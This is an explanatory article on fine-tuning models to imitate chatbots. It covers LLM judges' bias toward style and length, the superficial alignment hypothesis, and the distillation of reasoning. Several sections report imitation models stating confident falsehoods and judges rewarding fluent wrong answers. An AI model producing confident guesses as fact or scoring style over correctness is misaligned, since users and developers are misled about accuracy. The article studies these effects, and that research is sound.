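| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
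| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

When trained on 150 million tokens, the imitator used lists in nearly the same cases as ChatGPT would on a second try. Most of the change came early. After the first 20 million tokens, its tone was already as authoritative as ChatGPT's, and only its use of lists kept rising steeply.

The first two rows cover only the cases where ChatGPT wrote a list or a summary, so a model that put a list in every answer would score 100% on the first row. The correlation in length is better evidence that the students had learnt when to write at length as well as how, because a model could not raise it by always writing long answers.

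The imitators also became less toxic. The researchers prompted them with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to produce offensive text, and scored the continuations with Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. The scores improved with more imitation data because the models learnt to abstain as ChatGPT did. Wang and colleagues saw a larger change on ToxiGen, a test designed to draw out hateful statements about particular groups. LLaMA-13B produced toxic text 82.6% of the time before training on ShareGPT and 2.5% afterwards.

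### A confident wrong answer

One of the study's examples, a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, shows how a rater could be misled. Both are reinforcement learning methods. REINFORCE tries a course of action, adds up the reward, and makes the actions it took more or less likely accordingly. The totals vary a lot by chance, which makes learning slow and unstable. An actor-critic algorithm adds a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation. The actor, which chooses the actions, learns from how far the result differed from that estimate, and this reduces the variation.

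ChatGPT opened with a short overview, gave a numbered list of three changes, and closed with a paragraph that began "Overall". Its second and third points correctly explain the critic and the reduced noise. Its first point, that actor-critic methods use function approximation, is weaker because REINFORCE usually uses it too.

The imitation model's answer has the same structure, with an overview, four bullet points and a closing paragraph that also begins "Overall". According to the first bullet point, REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic, so the fourth point, that REINFORCE relies on the critic's estimate, is also wrong. The third point describes REINFORCE as learning "the policy and actor separately", although the actor is the policy. The researchers call the answer completely inaccurate, which is slightly harsh because the opening sentence correctly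 mentions a policy and a value component. The rest would not help a student, but only a reader who already knew the subject would notice.

### Why the raters and GPT-4 missed the errors

Gudibande and colleagues blame the crowd workers' lack of expertise and time. The workers chose between two fluent answers on almost any subject, and judging confident wording and clear layout is much quicker than judging facts. Other researchers tested this explanation directly in the same year.

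Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave several chatbots hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers marked the factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 examples themselves. The workers missed errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, perhaps because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone would not show a bias, since good answers may also sound more assured, but the experiment with hidden instructions is strong evidence of one.

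Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted the errors themselves. They took 40 general questions from Vicuna's test and had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each, varying the length, the grammar and the number of mistakes. Then they had crowd workers, experts and two models compare the answers in pairs, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Four of the twelve kinds matter most here:

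| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

The major errors were obvious. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Even so, crowd workers rated such answers 55 points above short correct ones, which by the Elo formula means they would prefer the bad advice about 58% of the time. The experts and both models ranked answers with major errors last of the four. GPT-4 was more lenient with minor errors, such as invented names and wrong numbers. It rated long answers containing several of them 110 points above short correct ones, equivalent to preferring them about 65% of the time.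 The models were told to consider the level of detail, which gave them some reason to mark down a short answer, but hardly enough to justify ranking it below one with several false statements.

This makes GPT-4's leniency towards the imitation models more puzzling, since it could evidently spot a bad mistake. Zheng and colleagues found part of the reason when they had GPT-4 mark answers to ten mathematics questions by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When told to work out its own solution first, it failed in 6 trials, often by repeating the mistake in front of it. It failed in only 3 when the researchers had it solve each problem separately and then gave it that solution as a reference. GPT-4 may also have known enough to reject the actor-critic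 answer, but a plausible explanation can easily mislead it when it hasn't first worked out its own answer.

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless defended model judges with good evidence. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with expert human raters 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 is therefore a cheap substitute for asking people which answer they prefer, but its agreement with them doesn't show that the preferred answer is true, because a judge with the same preferences will also agree with them when they are wrong. Gudibande and colleagues had similarly suggested, after GPT-4's ratings matched those of their crowd workers, that language models may reproduce some human biases.

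### How firm the benchmark result is

The researchers listed three things that might change their conclusions:

- OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training data, which may have included some of the benchmark questions and so inflated its scores.
- They had only fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. An imitator could also use ChatGPT to rank or criticise a student's answers during reinforcement learning.
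- They had collected their data by simple methods, and a more careful choice of requests might teach more for the same number of tokens.

The possible leak of benchmark questions affects only the measured gap between the imitation models and ChatGPT. It could not explain why the imitation models did no better than the LLaMA models they started from.

Other groups posed a stronger challenge when they trained LLaMA on ShareGPT and did see gains. In Wang and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-13B rose from 42.3 to 49.3 on MMLU and from 14.5 to 27.0 on grade-school mathematics. Its score fell from 43.2 to 30.5 on questions in other languages. They concluded that imitation data can improve a model significantly if it covers a wide enough range of skills. Their model still remained well behind ChatGPT, which scored 67.9 on MMLU and 76.0 on the mathematics problems.

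Wang and colleagues gave the models no worked examples on MMLU, so some of that gain could come from learning to answer in the expected format. Zheng and colleagues gave five, as the Berkeley study had, and LLaMA-13B still rose from 47.0 to 52.1 after training on their full set of conversations. They also trained smaller models on different amounts of data:

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | GPT-4's mark out of ten |
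|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 70.0 | 7.94 |

Training on three thousand conversations brought the model's GPT-4 rating close to its final level but barely changed its MMLU score. The remaining data raised MMLU by almost ten points, with little change in the GPT-4 rating. These results contradict the Berkeley finding that broad imitation brings no benchmark gain at all, but they support its main point that a student model picks up the teacher's style long before it approaches the teacher's knowledge. The reason for the disagreement is uncertain because the studies used different data mixtures and training settings, and the Berkeley team stopped at 150 million tokens.

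The Berkeley researchers softened their wording between versions of the paper. In the 2023 abstract, they concluded that model imitation "is a false promise". In the 2024 abstract, they wrote that it can be useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but "falls short" in many other ways. In both versions, they recommended building better base models over collecting more imitation data.

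### Judges since 2023

Developers still use language models as judges, and researchers still find that style influences these judges. Wang and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 favored long and varied text, and its judgments of their 13-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges to rate answers on five separate criteria as well as overall. Across the models they compared, the style score predicted the overall score almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.999 over four judges, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. They also altered one model's answers. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's overall score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious,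 sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is not quite even, since a changed fact may affect one sentence and sarcasm affects all of them, but a developer who trained a model to score well with this judge would have little reason to worry about facts. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a related "concreteness bias", in which judges give higher ratings to answers with figures, technical terms and cited authorities, whether or not those details are correct.

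Human votes have the same problem to some degree. Chatbot Arena, a public site begun by the Vicuna team, ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the site's rankings changed when it corrected for length and markdown formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a 12.9% preference for longer responses in people and a 17.3% preference in model judges.

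Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judge models from 2024 and 2025 and found almost no preference for whichever answer came first, a bias that had been severe in 2023. Preferences about length now varied by model. Three judges favoured answers padded to nearly three times the length, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version.

The preference for formatting was much more persistent. Soumik gave the judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so an unbiased judge would score 0. GPT-4o scored 0.10, and the other four scored between 0.40 and 0.76. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of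 the time.

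## Why fine-tuning on chatbot outputs changes manner more than knowledge

A chatbot's style recurs in nearly every answer it gives, while most of its facts appear once or a few times. A sample of those answers used for fine-tuning therefore contains thousands of examples of the style but very few of any one fact. The base model can also produce much of that style already, so fine-tuning only has to make it more likely.

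### How little text imitation involves

The largest Berkeley run used 150 million tokens of imitation data. LLaMA-13B had already trained on about 1 trillion tokens, or roughly 6,700 for every imitation token. Gudibande and colleagues give "1000x less data than pre-training" as an example of the difference, but the gap was wider than that even in their largest run. Vicuna-7B's full set of conversations had 370 million tokens, about one for every 2,700 tokens of pretraining.

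The fact that Canberra is Australia's capital appears many times, in many wordings, in a trillion tokens of web text, but may appear only once in a set of chatbot conversations. Most of the facts ChatGPT has learned never appear in such a set. Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT learned far more from the web than LLaMA did, and that matching ChatGPT broadly would require an imitation dataset much closer in size to a pretraining corpus.

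Size alone can't be the whole explanation, because the same 150 million tokens were enough to change the student's style almost completely.

### What a repeated format and a single fact contribute

In each training update, a program takes a batch of text and computes the gradient, which gives the change in each weight that would lower the loss fastest. The Berkeley team used batches of 32 blocks of 2,048 tokens, or 65,536 tokens per update, so one pass through 150 million tokens took about 2,300 updates.

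The model's last step computes a score *z<sub>k</sub>* for every token *k* in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>*. If the correct next token is *y*, the gradient of the loss with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

The last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training therefore pushes the correct token's score up with a strength of 1 − *p<sub>y</sub>*, which is 0.99 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.01 and 0.05 if the probability was 0.95. A stylistic word and a factual one that are equally unlikely get the same push from a single occurrence, so the difference in how well the model learns them comes from how often the push recurs and whether other examples push the same way.

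Suppose, as an invented example, that 20,000 answers in the dataset follow an introductory sentence with a numbered list, or about nine answers per update. Each makes a list more likely after an introduction, whatever the subject, so their effects add up until the student starts lists about as often as ChatGPT does. A fact that appears once affects only one of the 2,300 updates, where it makes up a few tokens among tens of thousands, and later updates can partly undo the change. The optimiser complicates this sketch by rescaling the gradient for each weight, but it doesn't change how often a fact appears.

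Learning one fact also does little to help the student model learn another. One example makes "Canberra" more likely after words about Australia, and another makes "Zazu" more likely after words about *The Lion King*. Both replies confidently state a specific name, and the student can learn to do that without learning the names.

OpenAI gave its customers similar advice in April 2023, recommending fine-tuning for specialised tasks and styles but calling it "less reliable for factual recall" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

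### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that fine-tuning mostly selects among things a base model can already do. Under its "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (instruction tuning and any reinforcement learning after it) teaches the model which format to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

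"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. These contained about 750,000 tokens, one two-hundredth as many as in the largest Berkeley dataset. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a story-writing forum on Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from SuperNI. They chose varied requests but kept the style of the answers uniform. For instance, they dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, and changed wikiHow's usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer".

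Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 requests. They rated its answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Bard and 65% with Davinci-003. They also tended to prefer it to a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, which had 52 times as many training examples. Adding just 30 sample dialogues to its training data greatly improved LIMA's handling of long conversations. With only 13 examples of declining a harmful request, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests.

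These results show that a thousand examples can give a strong base model the manner of an assistant. They are weaker evidence about knowledge, because crowd workers' preferences depend so much on style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) demonstrated the problem with two copies of Llama-3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On a test of school mathematics, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, judging the same answers with LIMA's comparison prompt, preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24%.

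### Which tokens fine-tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for evidence that did not depend on preferences. They compared tuned models with their base models one token at a time:

1. The tuned model answers a request, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the request and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and ranks every possible next token.
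3. The researchers record where the tuned model's choice falls in that ranking. They call the position "unshifted" if the choice ranks first, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

Across 1,000 requests, the base model ranked first 77.7% of the tokens written by the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, and ranked 92.2% in its top three. Similarly few tokens fell outside the base model's top three when Mistral was compared with its tuned version, and Llama-2 with Vicuna v1.5, an imitation model.

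Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety. They included "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot", "sorry" and the start of "Remember", which usually introduced a closing reminder. In one answer, the tuned model named the Chihuahua and gave its weight and length. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model ranked most of those words first. The two models differed most near the beginning of an answer and less as it went on.

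If the base model already has the knowledge, a suitable prompt should bring it out without further training. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, which puts general instructions and three sample exchanges before every request. The sample answers acknowledge the question, list several detailed points, and end with a summary and a disclaimer. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat the tuned versions on ratings that covered helpfulness, factuality and engagement.

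Tuning can have a large effect even when it shifts few tokens. The base model ranks each next word given the tuned model's previous words, so an early "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal while every word after it counts as unshifted. The experiment does show that the base model could produce most of the content once the tuned model's earlier words had set the direction of the answer.

### How a better-informed teacher trains a student to guess

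Some of a teacher's answers contain facts that the student lacks. Three researchers have argued that copying such answers makes a model less truthful.

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, considered a model that learns by imitating a human expert. An expert who knows more than the model has less need to ask questions or look things up, and the model copies that behaviour without having the knowledge behind it. Let *x* be what the expert does and *h* the information that only the expert has. The best a model can do without *h* is to match

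$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing *h* and then treating the guess as an observation. Suppose a teacher knows that a village church dates from 1871, and the student has only a rough idea that such churches are Victorian. A student that imitates the teacher as well as it can will pick a Victorian year and state it with the teacher's confidence. Gao considers this dangerous partly because a reader can't tell from the answer that it was a guess.

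John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported. He compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure for reading answers from it. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on a question about the genre teaches the model to answer from the graph. If the graph lacks the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct answer, *Solo*, teaches the model to answer even when the graph lacks the fact. Schulman predicted that small models trained by Alpaca's method would make up facts more often.

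Goldberg (2023) limited the argument to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge, which excludes tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story. On factual questions, a student model might simply memorise the teacher's answers, which does little good or harm. But if training achieves its aim and the student generalises, it learns to answer questions even when it lacks the knowledge. Goldberg added that an open model trained on GPT's outputs might also learn to decline questions that it could answer but GPT could not.

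Together these arguments give four cases:

| | Student knows the answer | Student does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher knows and answers** | Student learns to state what it knows | Student learns to guess |
| **Teacher does not know and says so** | Student learns to withhold what it knows | Student learns to admit ignorance |

Training on a teacher's outputs is harmless when the student has the same knowledge, but it teaches the student to guess more as the teacher's advantage grows. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers may want to avoid imitating better models. Filtering out the harmful examples is difficult because nobody has a list of what the student knows. The table also assumes that the teacher admits ignorance, which Davinci-003 failed to do in many of Alpaca's mathematics answers.

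All three researchers saw reinforcement learning as a possible remedy, because the student then produces its own answers and loses reward for bad guesses. Whether this works depends on how answers are scored. Vempala points out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring "I don't know" as badly as an error encourages a model to guess, and proposes giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

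### A test with known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. To find out which facts the model could already recall, they used short questions built from Wikidata, such as where a town is located or who founded an organisation. They asked each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then built fine-tuning datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on separate questions.

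The model learnt unknown facts far more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, by which time it had learnt most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that stage the unknown examples were neither useful nor harmful, and removing them barely changed the score. They did their damage later, as the model memorised them over 50 passes. A simple formula described most of the variation in accuracy, in percent:

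$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of examples in the dataset, and the other two terms count the known and unknown examples the model had learnt. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it.

The damage extended to facts the base model had known well. Training it on unknown facts alone lowered its accuracy on the best-known category from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on question types absent from the training data, as the guessing argument predicts.

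*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work by Sun and colleagues, who found that newly learnt names became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Some of the errors could therefore come from the model repeating new facts where they don't belong, rather than from a general habit of guessing.

The clearest evidence for a learnt habit comes from an experiment that changed the training answers. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong. The model trained on the original answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. The change prevented many errors but also lost some correct answers, and further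 training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

The extent of this harm in imitation models is less certain. Gekhman and colleagues studied one model and very short answers, and they saw the worst effects after 50 passes through the training data. The Berkeley team made only one pass, which may leave most unfamiliar facts unlearnt. In an experiment closer to imitation, which Gekhman and colleagues cite, another team fine-tuned a model on text from either a plain pretrained model or a version that could retrieve documents. The retrieval version's text was better informed, but it made the fine-tuned model less factual.

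### Skill that grows with more examples

Gekhman and colleagues disputed the claim that fine-tuning teaches only style. When they fine-tuned a model on facts it already knew, the choice of facts affected how many it could recall afterwards. Overall accuracy was 43.6% after training on facts the base model sometimes got right, and 40.5% after training on facts it always got right.

Raghavendra and colleagues made a broader objection. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that take several steps. Performance *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as

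$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where *b* depends on the model and the task. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in data multiplies performance by the same factor, so a thousand examples leave plenty of room for improvement.

They then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. After 100 examples, the models had largely stopped making formatting mistakes, but their reasoning mistakes kept decreasing up to the full training set of 7,500 mathematics problems. The hypothesis correctly predicted that models learn style quickly, but improvement continued for longer than it predicted.

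They also added new facts through fine-tuning. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended, fine-tuned the model on one question about each, and tested it on a second question that required a further step. For example, they trained it on which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, then tested it on who that artist's father was. The base model's score on the test questions rose from 12% to 37%. The score of a copy first trained on multi-step questions rose from 27% to 55%, although invented details about the events remained a major source of error.

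These are good objections to the claim that fine-tuning adds no capability. They are weaker against the explanation for the imitation gap, because every gain came from examples aimed at the skill or facts in the test. The Berkeley team's targeted dataset worked for the same reason. In a broad collection of chatbot conversations, nearly all the text shows the chatbot's style, but only a small share of it covers any one skill.

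### What changes inside the model

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "superficial". Zhou and colleagues wrote that a model learns its knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues tested a stricter reading, in which a model learns all its knowledge in pretraining and a few examples bring it to its best performance. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) instead proposed measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, given free access to a model's weights. That length includes the compressed size of any prompt, training examples or extra weights the program needs.

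By this measure, some large improvements need very little information. Three base models from 2025 scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. This kind of improvement appears to depend on pretraining, since the best score the researchers got from an untrained copy of the smaller Olmo3-7B was 1.1%.

Gaining the last few points can require a much longer program. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score of 58.4%. After its developers' own post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly makes existing abilities easier to reach. But SmolLM3's best score also rose to 82.8%. This apparent gain in skill is again an effect of targeted examples,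 because the post-training data included practice problems for the same mathematics test. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning is less superficial than style.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared the internals of base and post-trained models. Post-training did not change where the models stored facts, though it adapted some of their representations of those facts and added new ones. The paper also examined directions, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers can add or remove to change its behaviour. The direction associated with truthfulness was nearly the same before and after post-training, and researchers could transfer it from the base model to the tuned one. The direction associated with refusing requests changed and transferred poorly, so post-training seems to create at least part of the tendency to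 refuse, rather than only selecting it from what the base model already had.

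## When capability does pass from teacher to student

In June 2023 researchers at Microsoft responded to the Berkeley study with Orca, a student built on LLaMA-13B. They prompted the teachers, ChatGPT and GPT-4, to explain their reasoning or work through each problem step by step, and trained Orca on millions of these explanations. Orca did much better than Vicuna on reasoning tests, though it still trailed GPT-4. Its data differed from Vicuna's in content and volume, so comparing the two models could not show which accounted for the improvement. Experiments with reasoning models in 2025 came closer to an answer.

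### Learning from long reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before answering. DeepSeek's R1 was one of the first to show users all of this text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. DeepSeek then had R1 generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on them, without any reinforcement learning for these student models.

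The main test was AIME 2024, an American contest of 30 mathematics problems for strong secondary-school students. R1 scored 79.8% and its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen base model of the same size without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and that model scored 47.0%.

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained much more in mathematics than in science. It scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. On GPQA's difficult science questions, where knowledge matters more, it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9%.

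Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tried to get a similar effect from 1,000 examples. They collected about 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and a solution for each. From these they chose 1,000, favouring difficult questions, long reasoning and a wide spread of subjects. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. They then made the model reason for longer by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and inserting the word "Wait". This raised the score to 56.7%, close to Gemini's 60.0%.

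In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) aimed for a large dataset instead. After more than 1,000 experiments on how to build it, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples of mathematics, code and science. The teacher was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. The student's average score on twelve tests rose from 24.0% to 55.3%.

A fourth team, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, used 17,000 examples from R1. The results on AIME 2024 were:

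| Starting model | Teacher | Examples | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 | 800,000 | Not reported | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1 | 17,000 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 1,200,000 | 15.0 | 69.0 |

Two of the teams started with the same model but measured it at 16.7% and 26.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30, so small gaps in this table mean little. That variation in measurement is far too small to explain the gains of 23 to 54 points, which come from tests with checkable answers, where a confident tone doesn't raise the score.

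The OpenThoughts student got worse on only one of the twelve tests. Its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions in many subjects, fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. Its score on the science test GPQA rose from 24.6%, about what guessing would give, to 53.7%, but 100,000 of its training examples were about science.

### Why written-out steps teach more than answers

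In one AIME problem that the s1 model solved, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The task is to find how many pile sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win, and the answer is 809.

A training example that gave only the answer, "809", would be almost useless for any other problem. The written solution shows how to work out who wins with the smallest piles, spot that the pattern repeats every five counters, and count the cases. Trying small cases and looking for a pattern are useful in many problems, and they recur throughout a set of worked solutions much as numbered lists recur in ChatGPT's answers. Fine-tuning can therefore teach these methods from little data, just as it teaches format quickly.

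The steps also help the student when it answers. Once it has written down who wins with four counters, it can use that line to work out who wins with five. A student trained to state the number immediately has no intermediate results to build on.

Li, Cao and colleagues tested which parts of the reasoning matter. They took 4,618 correct solutions by an early version of QwQ-32B, damaged them in different ways, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

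| Training data | Average score, % |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Intact reasoning | 66.3 |
| Reasoning that led to wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Two thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5 |
| All the steps deleted, explained solution kept | 49.5 |

The paper prints 56.7 for the untrained model, but the four scores it lists average 54.2.

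Training on wrong answers lowered the student's score by only about three points, while deleting the reasoning erased the whole gain. The examples in the last row still contained a correct solution with an explanation, roughly what a chatbot gives its users, but training on them left the student worse than before. The content of the steps also mattered, since replacing every digit at random reduced the average to 2.7%.

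Training on the version with two thirds of the steps deleted reproduced the imitation gap in a reasoning model. The student copied the manner of careful reasoning, using words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before and writing nine times as much, but its accuracy did not improve.

Other teams also found that wrong answers do little harm if they include the reasoning. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set correct. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of filtering out bad answers, and none was clearly better than keeping everything. Most of Alpaca's answers to mathematics problems were wrong too, but they were so short that they showed little method for a student to learn.

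Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their student model could already reason, because its pretraining text contained a lot of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. This extends the superficial alignment hypothesis from style to skill. Li, Cao and colleagues got similar gains when they updated fewer than 5% of the model's parameters, which provides some support for this explanation. If it is right, a weaker base model should gain less from the same examples.

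### Small students and strong teachers

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found this pattern when they trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long reasoning with short solutions, both by 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. They also compared a teacher with 72 billion parameters to one with 3 billion. Each score in the table, which shows five of the students, is an average over five mathematics tests:

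| Student | Long reasoning | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and the larger ones did better with long reasoning. The researchers suspect that small models lack the mathematical knowledge to use long reasoning, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a smaller disadvantage with it. For the 3-billion-parameter student, mixing one part long reasoning with four parts short solutions gave 45.9%, better than either alone. The researchers also applied Lin and colleagues' token comparison and found that training had mostly shifted stylistic words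 such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

These comparisons left out the students' scores before training. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the experiment with those scores included and found that most distilled students scored lower after training. Much of the earlier study had therefore measured which teacher lowered scores less. The students were already instruction-tuned and good at mathematics, so training may have been more likely to hurt than help them.

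Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were on average more than 30 points ahead of the students, and included every example that each teacher solved correctly. Most students now improved. The smallest still often did better with the smaller teacher, but a clearly stronger teacher produced students that were as good or better, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. The test sets were small and most results came from a single run, so the findings for individual tasks are tentative.

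The problem persists in newer models. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reviews research in which small students got much worse after training on even a small amount of long reasoning, and did not always gain from the strongest teacher. A teacher's own test scores also don't reliably predict how well it teaches. QwQ-32B taught the OpenThoughts students better than R1 did, although R1 scored higher on several of the tests, by 23 points on one.

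### Skills and habits in agents

A trajectory is a record of the actions, such as opening a page or running a test, that an agent takes to complete a task. In 2026 researchers used trajectories to study both the skill and the working habits that a student acquires.

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, measured skill with a closed teacher, Gemini 3 Pro. The teacher invented and attempted 3,000 tasks on six websites, including a shop and a forum. A judge, also Gemini 3 Pro, kept the 2,322 trajectories that appeared to succeed, and the researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-9B on them. The student's success rate rose on tasks it had not seen, including tasks on a business platform that was absent from the training data:

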